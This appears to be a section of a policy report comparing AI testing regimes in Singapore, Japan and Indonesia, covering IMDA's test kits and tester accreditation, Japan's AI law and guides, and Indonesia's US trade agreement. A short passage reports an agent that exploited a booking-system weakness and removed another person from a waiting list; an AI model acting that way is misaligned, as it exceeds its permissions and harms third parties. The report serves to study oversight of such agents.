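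Chatbots needed different tests because they can fail in many more ways than a program that picks a label. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) offers voluntary guidelines for products built on large language models. It covers four risks, which AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* lists as hallucination (invented facts), undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to prompts designed to trick the system. The foundation, an IMDA subsidiary, provides software that runs the kit's benchmarks on a company's own product. IMDA drew on a pilot in which more than 30 companies took part in real-world tests, and more than 60 companies commented on the draft.

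These tests are for finished applications, whereas most AI testing elsewhere concentrates on the underlying model. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the report on the pilot, gives two reasons for this choice. A hospital can tolerate fewer errors than a customer service desk, and connecting a model to existing records and software adds places where something can fail. This approach also suits a country that cannot count on seeing new models before their release, because it can test any application available in its own market.

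On 14 October 2026 IMDA added a kit for testing AI agents. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, explained why agents need their own tests with an example from Australia, where an agent asked to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the user got a place could have passed the agent. Testers who use the kit also examine which tools the agent used, what information it opened and whether it kept to its permissions, according to Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*.

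AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) describes four steps. For a hospital agent that books appointments, a tester would first list the risks, such as the agent opening the wrong patient's record. The tester would then design a test, perhaps by asking for a routine booking while another patient's record is within the agent's reach. Next, the tester would read the logs to see what the agent did. Finally, the hospital would keep monitoring the agent and repeating the tests.

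IMDA consulted more than 20 companies on the agent kit, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the telecoms operator Singtel. Their advice is valuable because they have seen agents fail in practice. Some of them also sell agents, so a ministry that borrows the kit should check whether it includes tests that sellers would have preferred to leave out.

IMDA has mapped AI Verify to NIST's framework, to its generative AI profile and to ISO/IEC 42001. It will have to update these mappings as NIST revises its framework.

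### The first five accredited testers

Many companies that want an outside test don't know whom to hire. To address this, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). The programme accredits testers and does not certify AI products. EDB is Singapore's investment promotion agency, and its interest in the programme suggests that Singapore sees testing as an industry as well as a safeguard.

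The AI Verify Foundation accredited the first five firms in October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, which set out the criteria before the launch, describes two assessments. In the technical one, the foundation checks a firm's claimed testing services against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit. In the other, it reviews the firm's track record, finances and capacity, and whether its abilities match what it advertises. Applicants pay no fees, but they must commit to doing business in Singapore and renew their accreditation after 12 months.

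Each firm's accreditation covers particular competencies. Ng cautioned that an accredited firm may be qualified to test only some kinds of AI, so a hospital has to check that a firm's accreditation covers the test it needs.

The programme is for firms that test generative AI applications, such as an assistant that drafts a radiologist's report. It probably would not cover software that only marks an X-ray as suspicious or clear, which HSA would still judge as a medical device.

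The one-year validity applies to the tester, not its results. The foundation warns that an assessment does not cover changes made to the system after testing. If the maker of a hospital's assistant updates the model every month, a test from November 2026 will be eleven versions out of date when the tester renews its accreditation in October 2027. The foundation also excludes risks that arise when the buyer connects the system to other companies' products, and leaves the decision to accept the remaining risk to the buyer.

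Other countries have no duty to recognise this accreditation. The foundation's criteria cite IMDA's own kit but not ISO/IEC 17025, the standard behind the international arrangement among accreditation bodies. The weight a report from one of the five firms carries in Jakarta will therefore depend on how much the Indonesian ministry trusts IMDA. That trust may be considerable, because few other governments vet AI testers at all.

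The foundation may be reluctant to reject firms, though, because it wants the industry to grow. It also offers accredited firms introductions to customers and a part in shaping future standards. The programme will be easier to trust once the foundation has publicly turned down some applicants or refused a renewal.

### Singapore's agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic

Singapore led the Network's joint tests in several languages, and in November 2024 it agreed to work with Britain and the European Union on AI safety. In 2026 it also turned to the companies that control the models.

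IMDA signed a memorandum with Microsoft on 12 June. Lee (2026) reports in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* that the two will develop test methods together, including ways to check how safely a model works in different languages. The agreement followed alarm over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws and that Anthropic had released only to selected firms. Microsoft does not lead in frontier models, but it has one of its own and rents out models from OpenAI and Anthropic through its cloud service. Singapore can learn a good deal by testing rented models, but it would be testing them after their release unless Microsoft or the developers agree to earlier access.

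The memorandum with Anthropic came on 14 October, when the company opened its Singapore office. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models* (Koh, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to hold technical exchanges with the digital ministry on evaluating its models, and to cooperate on skills and responsible adoption. Michael Sellitto, the company's head of policy for the region, said that Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased models. Any organisation may apply to a separate programme for cybersecurity work.

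Singapore is also a customer of Anthropic and an investor in it. More than 1,500 officers at the government's technology agency use Anthropic's coding tool, and GIC, the sovereign wealth fund, led a $30 billion funding round in February 2026. These ties could make Anthropic listen to Singapore more than to most governments of its size. They also give Singapore a financial reason to be lenient with the company. Nothing suggests that it has been, but a foreign ministry that reads a Singaporean evaluation of an Anthropic model should know about these ties.

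### Wong's incident-reporting pilot

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents on 28 October, at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports his premise that most of what governments know about frontier models' safety comes from the developers. Businesses and public bodies that use the models also see failures, including near misses that no law requires them to report.

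Interested countries would first agree on common incident categories and on what information to share. They would then collect reports, exchange them securely and find out what goes wrong before considering a wider scheme. Suppose an AI assistant in a Singapore hospital changes a prescription without permission and a nurse notices in time. Under the pilot, Singapore's government could pass on a report, and a Norwegian hospital using the same assistant could check its logs for the same fault.

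Wong compared this to aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. The comparison is good, but aviation has advantages that AI lacks. Countries require airlines to report accidents, and many protect pilots who report their own mistakes. A hospital that reports a failure of its AI assistant may worry about lawsuits and its contract with the supplier. The pilot programme will need confidentiality rules before it gets many honest reports.

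Wong also suggested dividing cooperation into topics, each led by a small group of countries from different regions, and building on existing work. Small groups suit Singapore, which has skilled testers but too few officials to follow every negotiation.

Singapore signed the September Call, but it is not on the list of Paris signatories that the Dutch government published on 10 November. Its absence is weak evidence of a refusal, because the Paris text was still open to new endorsements after the meeting, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The text also contains a commitment close to Wong's proposal. In the version from the Government of the Netherlands, signatories recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing timely information about serious ones, and agree to explore whether a cooperation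 mechanism would help.

### Japan's imported standards and home-made guides

Japan began by adopting translations of international standards as Japanese Industrial Standards, its national standards. It adopted ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI vocabulary, in 2023 and ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management, in August 2025. The requirements are unchanged, so auditors in Japan and Germany check companies against the same clauses. Japan has to find test methods elsewhere because neither standard provides them.

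Japan's AI Safety Institute, set up in February 2024 inside a public agency for information technology, has written some of that material. One of its guides lists ten aspects of a system that evaluators should examine, including harmful output, fairness, privacy and robustness. Another explains red teaming, in which testers attack a system as a hostile user would. Like AI Verify, the guides let users set their own pass mark. Japan has good reason to write its own material, because the automated judge in the Network's joint tests did worse in Japanese than in most other languages.

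The institute has also mapped Japan's guidelines for business to NIST's framework. Like IMDA, it will have to update its crosswalks as the framework changes.

Japan has relied on the Network for its testing partners, and it led the Network's February 2025 exercise with Singapore. Anthropic signed a memorandum with Japan's institute in October 2025, when it opened its Tokyo office, and reached an agreement with Singapore a year later.

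### A law without penalties, and its review

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The law set up an AI strategy headquarters under the prime minister and required the government to write a national plan and draw up guidelines that follow international norms. Officials may study cases where AI has violated people's rights and advise the companies responsible. Under the Act, companies should cooperate, but there are no fines and no one is required to test a product before release.

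Japan's government adopted its first AI plan in December 2025 and had a draft of the second by July 2026. According to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy Headquarters* (2026), Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the strategy headquarters that the government would strengthen the AI Safety Institute and review the Act and related rules so that it could evaluate high-performance AI. She gave misuse in cyberattacks as an example of the new risks.

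Takaichi did not say whether companies would have to hand over models for testing. A review could lead to that requirement, or to a bigger budget and more voluntary agreements. Most of her speech was about increasing the use of AI, with public money for robots and industry-specific AI, and a thorough overhaul of existing rules on the assumption that people will use AI. A government with those priorities will probably try to test the most capable models without adding much work for everyone else.

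### The Hiroshima process and its Friends Group

Japan's largest contribution to common rules is the Hiroshima process, which produced the G7's code of conduct and the questionnaire that companies answer for the OECD. To reach countries beyond the G7, Japan added the Friends Group in May 2024, a voluntary body for governments that support the same principles. The group had 59 member countries and regions in November 2025 (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Report on International Trends*, 2025) and about 70 by July 2026 (Onishi, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Japan's statement to a UN meeting). A second version of the questionnaire, released in 2026, is shorter so that smaller companies can take part.

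The Friends Group gathers support easily because a government can join by endorsing principles, without passing a law or accepting anyone's test results. Its 70 members are therefore weaker evidence of commitment than they might seem, and only 19 organisations submitted the first voluntary reports, published in 2025. But members do meet, and 190 people attended the group's second meeting in person, in Tokyo in March 2026. A country that has already agreed on terms and principles there will find it easier to adopt a shared test later.

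Takaichi's involvement in this work goes back further than most leaders'. In 2016, as communications minister, she proposed at a meeting of G7 ministers that countries discuss principles for developing AI. In her message to the March meeting, Takaichi (2026) called for countries to share an interoperable AI "ecosystem", in which systems and rules from different countries work together.

In February 2025 Japan, along with Canada, also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the Council of Europe (2025) calls the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty does not bind Japan unless Japan ratifies it. It deals with governments' duties and contains no test method, so a Japanese hospital could not use it to decide which X-ray reader to buy.

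### Japan's agreements with the United States

On 28 October 2025 Japan and the United States signed a Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum of cooperation that covers AI alongside fields such as quantum computing and nuclear fusion. The two governments promised to support exports of each other's AI technology and said that CAISI and the Japanese institute would work together on measurement and standards. That December, Japan and Singapore both joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on chip and AI supply chains. In November 2026 Japan, the United States, Britain and others planned further work on AI supply chain security, as *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports.

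These agreements mostly concern who supplies the technology. Japan has committed much more firmly to American chips and models than to American tests. This fits its record in 5G, where it wrote supplier conditions into its licences but used the same standard as everyone else. The exception is the cooperation between CAISI and the Japanese testing institute. If the two agree on a way to measure something, Japanese companies will probably treat it as the normal method at home.

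Japan has meanwhile kept working with Europe. In April 2026 Takaichi and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, agreed to promote governance along the lines of the Hiroshima process and to deepen cooperation on the safety and security risks of AI models, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Macron also backed her plan to host an AI summit.

### Did Japan sign in Paris?

Published accounts of the Paris meeting on 9 November 2026 disagree about Japan. Canada's list, published that day, names six governments but not Japan, and includes the Tokyo company Sakana AI. The Dutch list of 10 November names nine governments, including Japan, but omits Sakana AI. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, a German news article from 11 November, that Prime Minister Takaichi called for more AI safety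 but did not sign. *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), from the Japanese news agency Jiji Press, covers her remarks but does not mention a signature.

Most likely, Japan added its name within a day and the German report relied on the earlier list. The Dutch list is the later of the two and comes from a government that signed the declaration. The text was also changing. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and both the Dutch version and the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification. On this evidence, Japan counts as a signatory.

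Japan was not among the first signatories of the September Call. The list has probably grown since then. It began with leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, and AsiaOne counted 22 countries by late October, though it may have counted differently. Because both lists are still open, the signatures so far don't show that Singapore prefers one text and Japan the other. The Paris text cites the Call as part of its groundwork, and a government could sign both without contradicting itself.

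Japan's signature in Paris shows that it will commit to common evaluation methods without the United States, which is on neither list. Takaichi told the meeting that loss of control and cyberattacks cross borders and need international cooperation. She also repeated her wish to host a summit soon, which gives Japan a reason to appear on as many lists as possible.

### The two countries side by side

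| | Singapore | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted unchanged | Very little in AI testing | ISO/IEC vocabulary and management standards, in translation |
| Wrote itself | AI Verify, kits for chatbots and agents, tester accreditation | Guides to evaluation and red teaming, guidelines for business, the AI Promotion Act |
| Mapped to others | NIST's framework and generative AI profile, ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST's framework |
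| Tests with | The Network, Microsoft, Anthropic | The Network, CAISI, Anthropic |
| Autumn 2026 texts | Signed the September Call; not on the Paris list of 10 November | On the Paris list of 10 November; not among the Call's first signatories |
| Next step | Incident-reporting pilot, more accredited firms | Review of the AI Promotion Act, a stronger institute, a summit |

The differences follow from size and position. Singapore has a small home market, so it gains less from a rule that only companies selling there would follow than from foreign firms coming to have their products tested. Japan has a market that companies want to sell in and a seat in the G7, so it can wait for an international text, translate it and still expect companies to comply.

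Singapore's tools are ready to use, but they are its own, so foreign regulators have to be persuaded to trust them. Foreign companies immediately recognise Japan's management standards, but a hospital can learn almost nothing from them about how a particular product performs. A ministry elsewhere could combine the two approaches by requiring companies to meet ISO/IEC 42001 and their products to undergo tests modelled on IMDA's.

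### Are they brokers?

Officials in Singapore and Japan like to present their countries as bridges between rivals. A country that plays this role should be able to point to something, such as a common test, that both sides accepted and would not have agreed on alone.

In late 2024 Singapore's IMDA organised a red-teaming exercise in which people from nine Asian countries, including China, Indonesia and Japan, looked for cultural bias in models such as Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. In May 2025 more than a hundred experts from around the world wrote the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research. Singapore's central bank is working with Mastercard, Visa and Ant International, a payments company with Chinese origins, on ways for AI agents to identify themselves across rival payment networks. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*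 (Lee, 2026) mentions that project in its report of a speech by the minister Tan Kiat How at a forum on China. Tan said countries need not regulate AI in the same way, and he asked for common ground on evaluation, on when extra safeguards should apply, and on sharing information about incidents.

These efforts have brought together experts and companies, but they have not led the American and Chinese governments to accept a common test. Yang, in *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore's Position in International Ethical Fragmentation*, supports the idea of Singapore as a bridge but points to a limit in the Consensus, which covers technical research and leaves out policy. Yang argues that the two are hard to separate, because culture and politics shape what people mean by "safety" and "risk". For example, experts can agree on how to draw a random sample from China's test questions on socialist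 values and still disagree about which answers are wrong.

Singapore's documents also lean toward the American side. Its crosswalks map to American and international texts, its company agreements are with American firms, and it belongs to the Network, which excludes China. An Indonesian official could reasonably see Singapore as a friendly member of the American side that is unusually willing to talk to the other one. Singapore's role is still useful. The payments project may be the most promising part, because a shared way to identify agents, like a phone standard, gives companies more reason to adopt it as others join.

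Japan has done more to recruit governments to shared principles than to broker agreements between governments. The Hiroshima process began among seven rich democracies, and the Friends Group has extended their principles to about ten times as many governments, but not to China. Japan also connects allies that disagree, working with the United States on exports and with France on model safety. Its planned summit would better test whether it can do more, depending on whether China attends and what China agrees to.

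### Do voluntary tools change anything?

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained the day after the Paris meeting that the declaration lacks teeth. The same complaint applies to nearly everything Singapore and Japan have built. A company can ignore AI Verify, skip the OECD's questionnaire and never hire an accredited tester. Companies that expect bad results have the most reason to do so.

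An invented example shows how much depends on the buyer. Suppose 100 chatbots are on sale to hospitals and 40 of them are unsafe. Half the makers of safe products pay for an accredited test, but only one in ten makers of unsafe products does. Of the 34 tested products, 4 are unsafe, or about 12%. Of the 66 untested products, 36 are unsafe, or about 55%. If hospitals ignore the tests, the scheme protects nobody, since all 100 products are still on sale. If hospitals buy only tested products, they avoid 36 of the 40 unsafe ones without any new law, and they would avoid the other four if the tests caught them. Buying only tested products would also give the makers of the 30 safe but untested ones a strong reason to pay for a test.

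Governments are large buyers and can set requirements for the AI they purchase. Japan's Digital Agency issued guidelines in May 2025 for ministries that buy generative AI. Singapore could go further by requiring a report from an accredited tester in public hospital contracts. Its accreditation scheme has only five firms, so a sudden requirement would create a queue for testing. Announcing it a year ahead would give other firms time to apply for accreditation.

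Voluntary work also makes later rules more practical. In the 1980s, some governments ordered their agencies to buy OSI equipment before suppliers had working products. Singapore's kits went through real tests before anyone proposed to make them compulsory, so a regulator who wants to cite them can see how they worked. Nobody has shown that the kits made products safer. The published figures, such as the number of companies in the pilot and members of the Friends Group, cover only participation. A list of faults that testers found and companies then fixed would be better evidence.

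The objection is hardest to answer for frontier models. Hospitals can refuse to buy an untested chatbot, but a purchasing rule in Singapore or Tokyo cannot make a developer show its next model to anyone before release. Singapore's two agreements with companies have not secured pre-release access. Japan has decided to review its law so that the government can evaluate advanced AI, which suggests that it, too, no longer expects cooperation alone to be enough.

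## What Indonesia has signed with China and with the United States

Singapore and Japan can revise their voluntary tools whenever they like, but Indonesia made two commitments to foreign governments in 2026, before it had an AI test of its own. On 19 February it signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States, making detailed promises about whose standards and laboratories it will accept. On 16 July it became a founding member of WAICO, which does not require its members to accept anyone's tests. For a health ministry that wants to test X-ray software, the trade agreement matters far more, although its main body never mentions artificial intelligence.

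### Jakarta's reasons, and where the trade agreement stands

Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister for economic affairs, has defended both commitments. He signed the WAICO agreement on a directive from President Prabowo Subianto at a cabinet meeting on 13 July, according to Antara News' *Indonesia joins China-initiated global AI cooperation body* (2026). He argued that Indonesia had to take part directly in global AI governance and help narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. In Antara News' *Indonesia ready to support open, inclusive AI ecosystem* (2026), he added that a founding member could influence WAICO's policies and structure, and that Indonesia wanted AI for farming, renewable energy and health care. China's president, Xi Jinping, promised members an open-source AI platform and five years of training programmes, which could help with those aims.

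Indonesia signed the American agreement for commercial reasons. Antara News' *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Budi Santoso, said it would give exporters more certainty and better access, and bring Indonesian industry into global supply chains. Indonesia sold $31 billion of goods to the United States in 2025. If trade stayed the same, each extra percentage point of tariff would cost about $310 million a year, enough to pay for 3,100 of the $100,000 product tests in the earlier example. To avoid that cost, a negotiator would readily give up some freedom to test foreign products.

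The agreement is not yet in force. It takes effect 90 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they choose another date. In August Airlangga said that talks under Section 301, the American law on unfair trade practices, had to finish before either country ratified (Ariesta, *Tarif Resiprokal RI-AS Ditargetkan Selesai Tahun Ini, Kerja Paksa Kena 10 Persen*, 2026). On 1 December Santoso's ministry was still working with other agencies to prepare for implementation (Indonesia Tribune, *Trade Minister Budi Santoso Meets with US Government Delegation for Trade Discussions*, 2026). Even if the governments exchanged their notices on 31 December, the agreement would by default take effect on 31 March 2027.

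Indonesia can't be sure what it will get in return. On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed tariffs of up to 18% on Indonesian goods after an investigation into excess industrial capacity. Indonesia's foreign ministry replied that the rates were not final, according to Antara News' *Indonesia to pursue dialogue with US over proposed 18 percent tariff* (2026). The trade agreement leaves each side free to impose such tariffs, and either side can withdraw from it on 30 days' notice.

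The technology clauses may outlast the tariff terms, as Priyandita and Lebang predicted soon after the signing, when the US Supreme Court had ruled parts of the tariff framework unlawful. Their prediction is reasonable because a president can change a tariff in a day, while a ministry that has rewritten its approval procedures will usually keep them.

### Is a model offered online a good?

The agreement's main body does not name AI, so every application to AI testing below is an inference from general wording that the two governments could read differently.

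Under Article 2.2 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Republic of Indonesia*, Indonesia must admit American goods "without additional conformity assessment requirements" if they comply with any of the following: applicable American or international standards, American technical regulations, or American or international assessment procedures. Indonesia must also treat American testing bodies at least as well as its own and help its agencies accept American procedures for goods that need no independent check in the United States. For those goods, the only evidence of compliance may be the maker's own declaration. The article doesn't require the United States to accept any Indonesian test in return.

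An X-ray machine with built-in diagnostic software is plainly a good, but a chatbot running on servers in Virginia probably isn't. The agreement covers services in a separate article, and "digital services" and American "products distributed digitally" in another. Indonesia also promises to delete its customs tariff lines for "intangible products". Together, these clauses suggest that a model offered online is a service. A downloaded program is harder to classify, because the text seems to treat it as a product but not necessarily as a good.

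Under its agreement with the United States, Indonesia's only duty on digital services is to avoid discriminating against American ones. It could require a test for every online model, provided that the same test applied to Chinese, European and Indonesian models. A rule that covered only the largest models would fall mostly on American companies, and Washington might call that discrimination. Jakarta could reply that the agreement's clauses on digital services taxes and value-added tax forbid discrimination "in law or in fact", but the clause on digital trade leaves those words out.

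### What an American approval would replace

The clause that would affect X-ray software most is in an annex to the *Indonesia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026), which the World Trade Institute has published online. It requires Indonesia to accept an authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as sufficient evidence that a medical device made in the United States meets Indonesian requirements. If the FDA requires no approval for a low-risk device, Indonesia can't require one either.

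Singapore also relies on American approvals, but it does so by choice and uses them to shorten its own review, whereas Indonesia would have to accept them as sufficient. The FDA judges devices for use in the United States, where tuberculosis is rare, so its approval is weak evidence of how well a program would read chest images from an old machine in Papua. A ministry could argue that approval for one purpose, such as detecting a collapsed lung, doesn't cover tuberculosis screening. That argument is sound unless the FDA has also approved the program for tuberculosis screening.

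The clause applies only to devices "manufactured in the United States", which is hard to apply to software that engineers in several countries may have written. It would probably not cover the programs that Siloam is bringing in, since Qure.ai is an Indian company and Mindpeak a German one. Indonesia could then require local tests from both while exempting their American competitors. WTO rules on technical barriers generally require equal treatment of similar products from different members, so India or Germany could object. Indonesian developers would have the same complaint but could not take it to an international body. The ministry might find it easiest to drop local tests for everyone.

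The annex also requires Indonesia to recognise audits under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, in which several regulators accept one inspection of a device maker's quality management. Indonesia may not impose requirements beyond the programme's. If the health ministry asked device makers for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as well, an American maker could call that an additional requirement.

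Another annex clause lets accredited American bodies test and certify information and communications technology (ICT) goods, which include phones, routers and laptops with built-in AI assistants. If an American organisation begins accrediting AI testers, as Singapore has, Indonesia may have to accept those testers' reports on the assistants even if they tested them only in English.

The word "applicable" in Article 2.2 could also allow a seller to claim that a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, satisfies the article even though no auditor has tested the product. Indonesia could prevent that claim by publishing, before it ratifies, a list of the standards it considers applicable to each kind of product.

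### Could Indonesia still require a test in Indonesian?

Indonesia has good reason to want such a test, because the International Network's joint exercises showed that models and the automated judges that score them behave differently across languages. The answer depends on the product. The last column of the table is inference.

| American product | Clauses most likely to apply | Could Indonesia require its own test before sale? |
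|---|---|---|
| Scanner with built-in diagnostic software | Article 2.2 and the clause on medical devices | Probably not |
| Diagnostic program that a hospital downloads or uses online | The clause on medical devices, if the FDA has authorised the program and it counts as made in the United States | Probably not |
| Laptop with a built-in assistant | Article 2.2 and the clause on ICT goods | Doubtful |
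| Chatbot or agent hosted abroad | The clause on digital trade | Yes, if every country's models face the same test |

For goods, Jakarta's best argument comes from the second paragraph of Article 2.2, which requires it to remove "duplicative or unnecessary" testing. A test in Indonesian isn't duplicative if no American laboratory has run one. Washington could answer that the first paragraph forbids additional assessment, with no exception for tests that aren't duplicative. Washington's reading of that paragraph is the better one, so a ministry shouldn't write rules that depend on winning the dispute.

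The ministry has safer options. Article 2.2 governs whether goods may enter the country, so a public hospital could still prefer products with good results in Indonesian when buying. The ministry could also ask hospitals to report errors after sale and suspend products that perform badly. Before ratification, Jakarta could ask Washington for a short joint statement that tests in Indonesian are not duplicative. This would do little harm to American companies, particularly if American laboratories could also run the test.

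Indonesia would also have to consult the public on any new rule. The annex commits it to publish drafts and the reasoning behind them online, give foreign and domestic parties time to comment, and consider their comments. American developers would certainly comment, and so could the Indonesian hospitals and patients' groups that now often learn of a regulation after ministers have signed it.

### Source code and model weights

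Article 3.4 bars Indonesia from making American companies hand over technology, source code or "other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. Regulators and courts may still require access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, but they must protect what they receive from unauthorised disclosure.

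Most AI tests would not raise the issue, because a tester who sends questions and marks the answers needs no source code. It arises when a regulator wants to look inside a model, because a model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, which are not source code in the usual sense. Weights could easily count as proprietary knowledge, so the ban may cover them. The exception may not, because it mentions only source code and algorithms expressed in it. Jakarta could reply that the exception should protect any genuine inspection. The drafters probably had ordinary software in mind, and adding model weights to the exception would remove the doubt.

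Even for source code, the exception covers only specific cases. A regulator investigating why an American program missed a group of tuberculosis patients could demand the code, but a rule that every seller must deposit its code before entering the market would look much more like the condition the article forbids.

The article does not apply to government procurement, so public hospitals could still require a local copy of the model as a condition of purchase. Private hospitals such as Siloam's may ask for the same in their contracts, because the article restricts only what the government demands. For a country without a market-access rule of its own, such contracts may be the most reliable way to inspect a foreign product.

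### Agreements and suppliers that concern Washington

Under Article 3.3, Indonesia must communicate with the United States before entering a new digital trade agreement with another country if the agreement jeopardises "essential U.S. interests". The article does not require US consent or specify who decides which interests are essential. WAICO's founding agreement probably falls outside it, since it grants no trade preferences and sets up an organisation of many countries. A treaty in which Indonesia and China accepted each other's AI test results would come much closer to being covered.

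Article 5.3 also lets Washington end its agreement with Indonesia and restore the tariff rate it announced in April 2025 if Indonesia signs a bilateral free trade or preferential economic agreement with a country that jeopardises those interests, and talks fail. The Supreme Court's ruling weakens that threat, but Washington has other ways to raise tariffs, as November's proposal showed. Indonesian officials would therefore have to weigh an agreement on test results against all their trade with the United States.

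The annex's clause on 5G and 6G could affect the choice of AI suppliers. Indonesia promises to use only communication technology suppliers that do not compromise the security of its ICT infrastructure, and to consult Washington about which ones fail that standard. The clause does not specify a technical test. Priyandita and Lebang argue that American threat assessments can regularly shape Indonesian purchasing through these consultations. The clause's list of infrastructure is open-ended because it begins with "including", so American officials might argue that it covers the data centres where hospitals' AI systems run. That would stretch a clause about communication technology, but the consultations could still influence purchasing without a ruling on whether the clause covers data centres.

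WAICO is more exposed to Article 5.2 of the main text, in which Indonesia agrees to cooperate, within its own laws, in restricting its nationals' dealings with companies on the US Entity List. Huawei and the AI developer Zhipu are both on the list, and both took part in the Shanghai conference where WAICO began. If WAICO's matching service introduced an Indonesian hospital to Huawei, Washington could ask Jakarta to discourage the purchase, whatever the product's test results. Article 5.1 could reach further, because if the United States restricted imports of Chinese AI on security grounds, it could ask Indonesia for a measure of equivalent effect. Jakarta would have room to refuse, because the duty applies only to concerns that both governments have identified as shared.

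### What Indonesia has at home

Indonesia has few AI rules of its own to compare with these promises. In December 2023, the digital ministry issued a circular on AI ethics that guides companies but carries no penalties. The financial regulator has published AI guidance for banks. The government has also planned two presidential regulations, one for a national AI roadmap and one on AI ethics.

A presidential regulation could usefully name the agency that decides what evidence a seller must provide, and this needs no new technology. Five institutions now share that job for medical AI. But a presidential regulation ranks below an act of parliament and cannot create criminal offences. If parliament ratifies the trade agreement by law, the agreement will outrank both planned regulations, so their drafters need to read its annex first.

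The National Standardization Agency (BSN) publishes Indonesia's national standards and represents the country in ISO. A separate committee accredits laboratories and belongs to the international arrangement among accreditation bodies. Indonesia therefore already has the institutions it would need to approve AI testers, but it lacks an agreed method to check them against.

Indonesian laboratories have much more experience testing equipment than AI models. The digital ministry runs a large centre near Jakarta that tests phones and radio equipment, work that the annex would open to American laboratories. Indonesians took part in Singapore's AI red-teaming exercise, but Indonesia is not a member of the International Network. The government has arranged for the British chip designer Arm to train 15,000 engineers in AI and semiconductors, according to Antara News' *US tariffs accelerate Indonesia-EU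 trade deal, Airlangga says* (2026). Most will presumably go into industry. If one in a thousand became a tester of AI products, Indonesia would have 15 testers, five times as many people as the ministry in the earlier example could spare for international work.

In talks about palm oil, Indonesia can propose its own national standard, whether or not the other side accepts it. The European Union wants proof that imports do not come from recently cleared forest, and Jakarta is pressing it to accept the Indonesian standard as part of that proof. Indonesia has no equivalent standard for AI, so in talks about AI its officials can only accept or refuse what others propose.

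### Malaysia and Vietnam

Malaysia and Vietnam also belong to WAICO and also depend on American customers, but they have gone about their own AI rules differently.

| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Founder, 16 July 2026 | Founder, 16 July 2026 | Joined 31 July 2026 |
| Reciprocal trade agreement with the United States | Signed February 2026 | Signed October 2025 | Framework announced October 2025 |
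| Domestic AI rules | Ethics circular; presidential regulations planned | Voluntary guidelines from 2024; work on a bill | AI law in force since 1 March 2026 |
| US tariff proposed in November 2026 | Up to 18% | Up to 18% | Up to 35% |

Malaysia is the country most like Indonesia. It signed with the United States first and WAICO second, and its AI guidelines are voluntary. It has more experience than Indonesia with using rival suppliers, because one of its two 5G networks uses European equipment and the other uses Chinese equipment.

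Vietnam wrote binding rules before it joined WAICO. Its AI law sorts systems by risk and places the heaviest duties on the riskiest. An American industry group asked for an 18-month delay. The law took effect on 1 March, but companies got part of what they wanted, because AI systems already used in health care, education and finance have until September 2027 to comply. The law gives Vietnam a concrete starting point in talks with either power. If American negotiators press it to soften a rule, it can ask for something in exchange. Vietnam's higher proposed tariff came from an investigation into industrial overcapacity, so it isn't evidence that Washington is punishing Vietnam for the law.

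### One policy or several ministries?

A deliberate strategy would explain both signatures, and so would ministries pursuing separate aims without much thought for the overlap.

The day after signing the WAICO agreement, Airlangga said that Indonesia was still involved in Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, and that the two schemes were "not necessarily at odds", according to Antara News' *Indonesia sees room for both China and US AI initiatives* (2026). He cited the trade agreement as the basis for digital cooperation with Washington. The president had ordered the signing and a deputy digital minister sat beside Airlangga, so his ministry was not acting alone. Indonesia has also concluded a trade agreement with the European Union, which still awaits ratification, and Airlangga wants the country to join the OECD by 2028, according to CNN Indonesia's *Incar Status Anggota Penuh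 OECD 2028, RI Siap Rampungkan 3 Aturan Ini* (2026).

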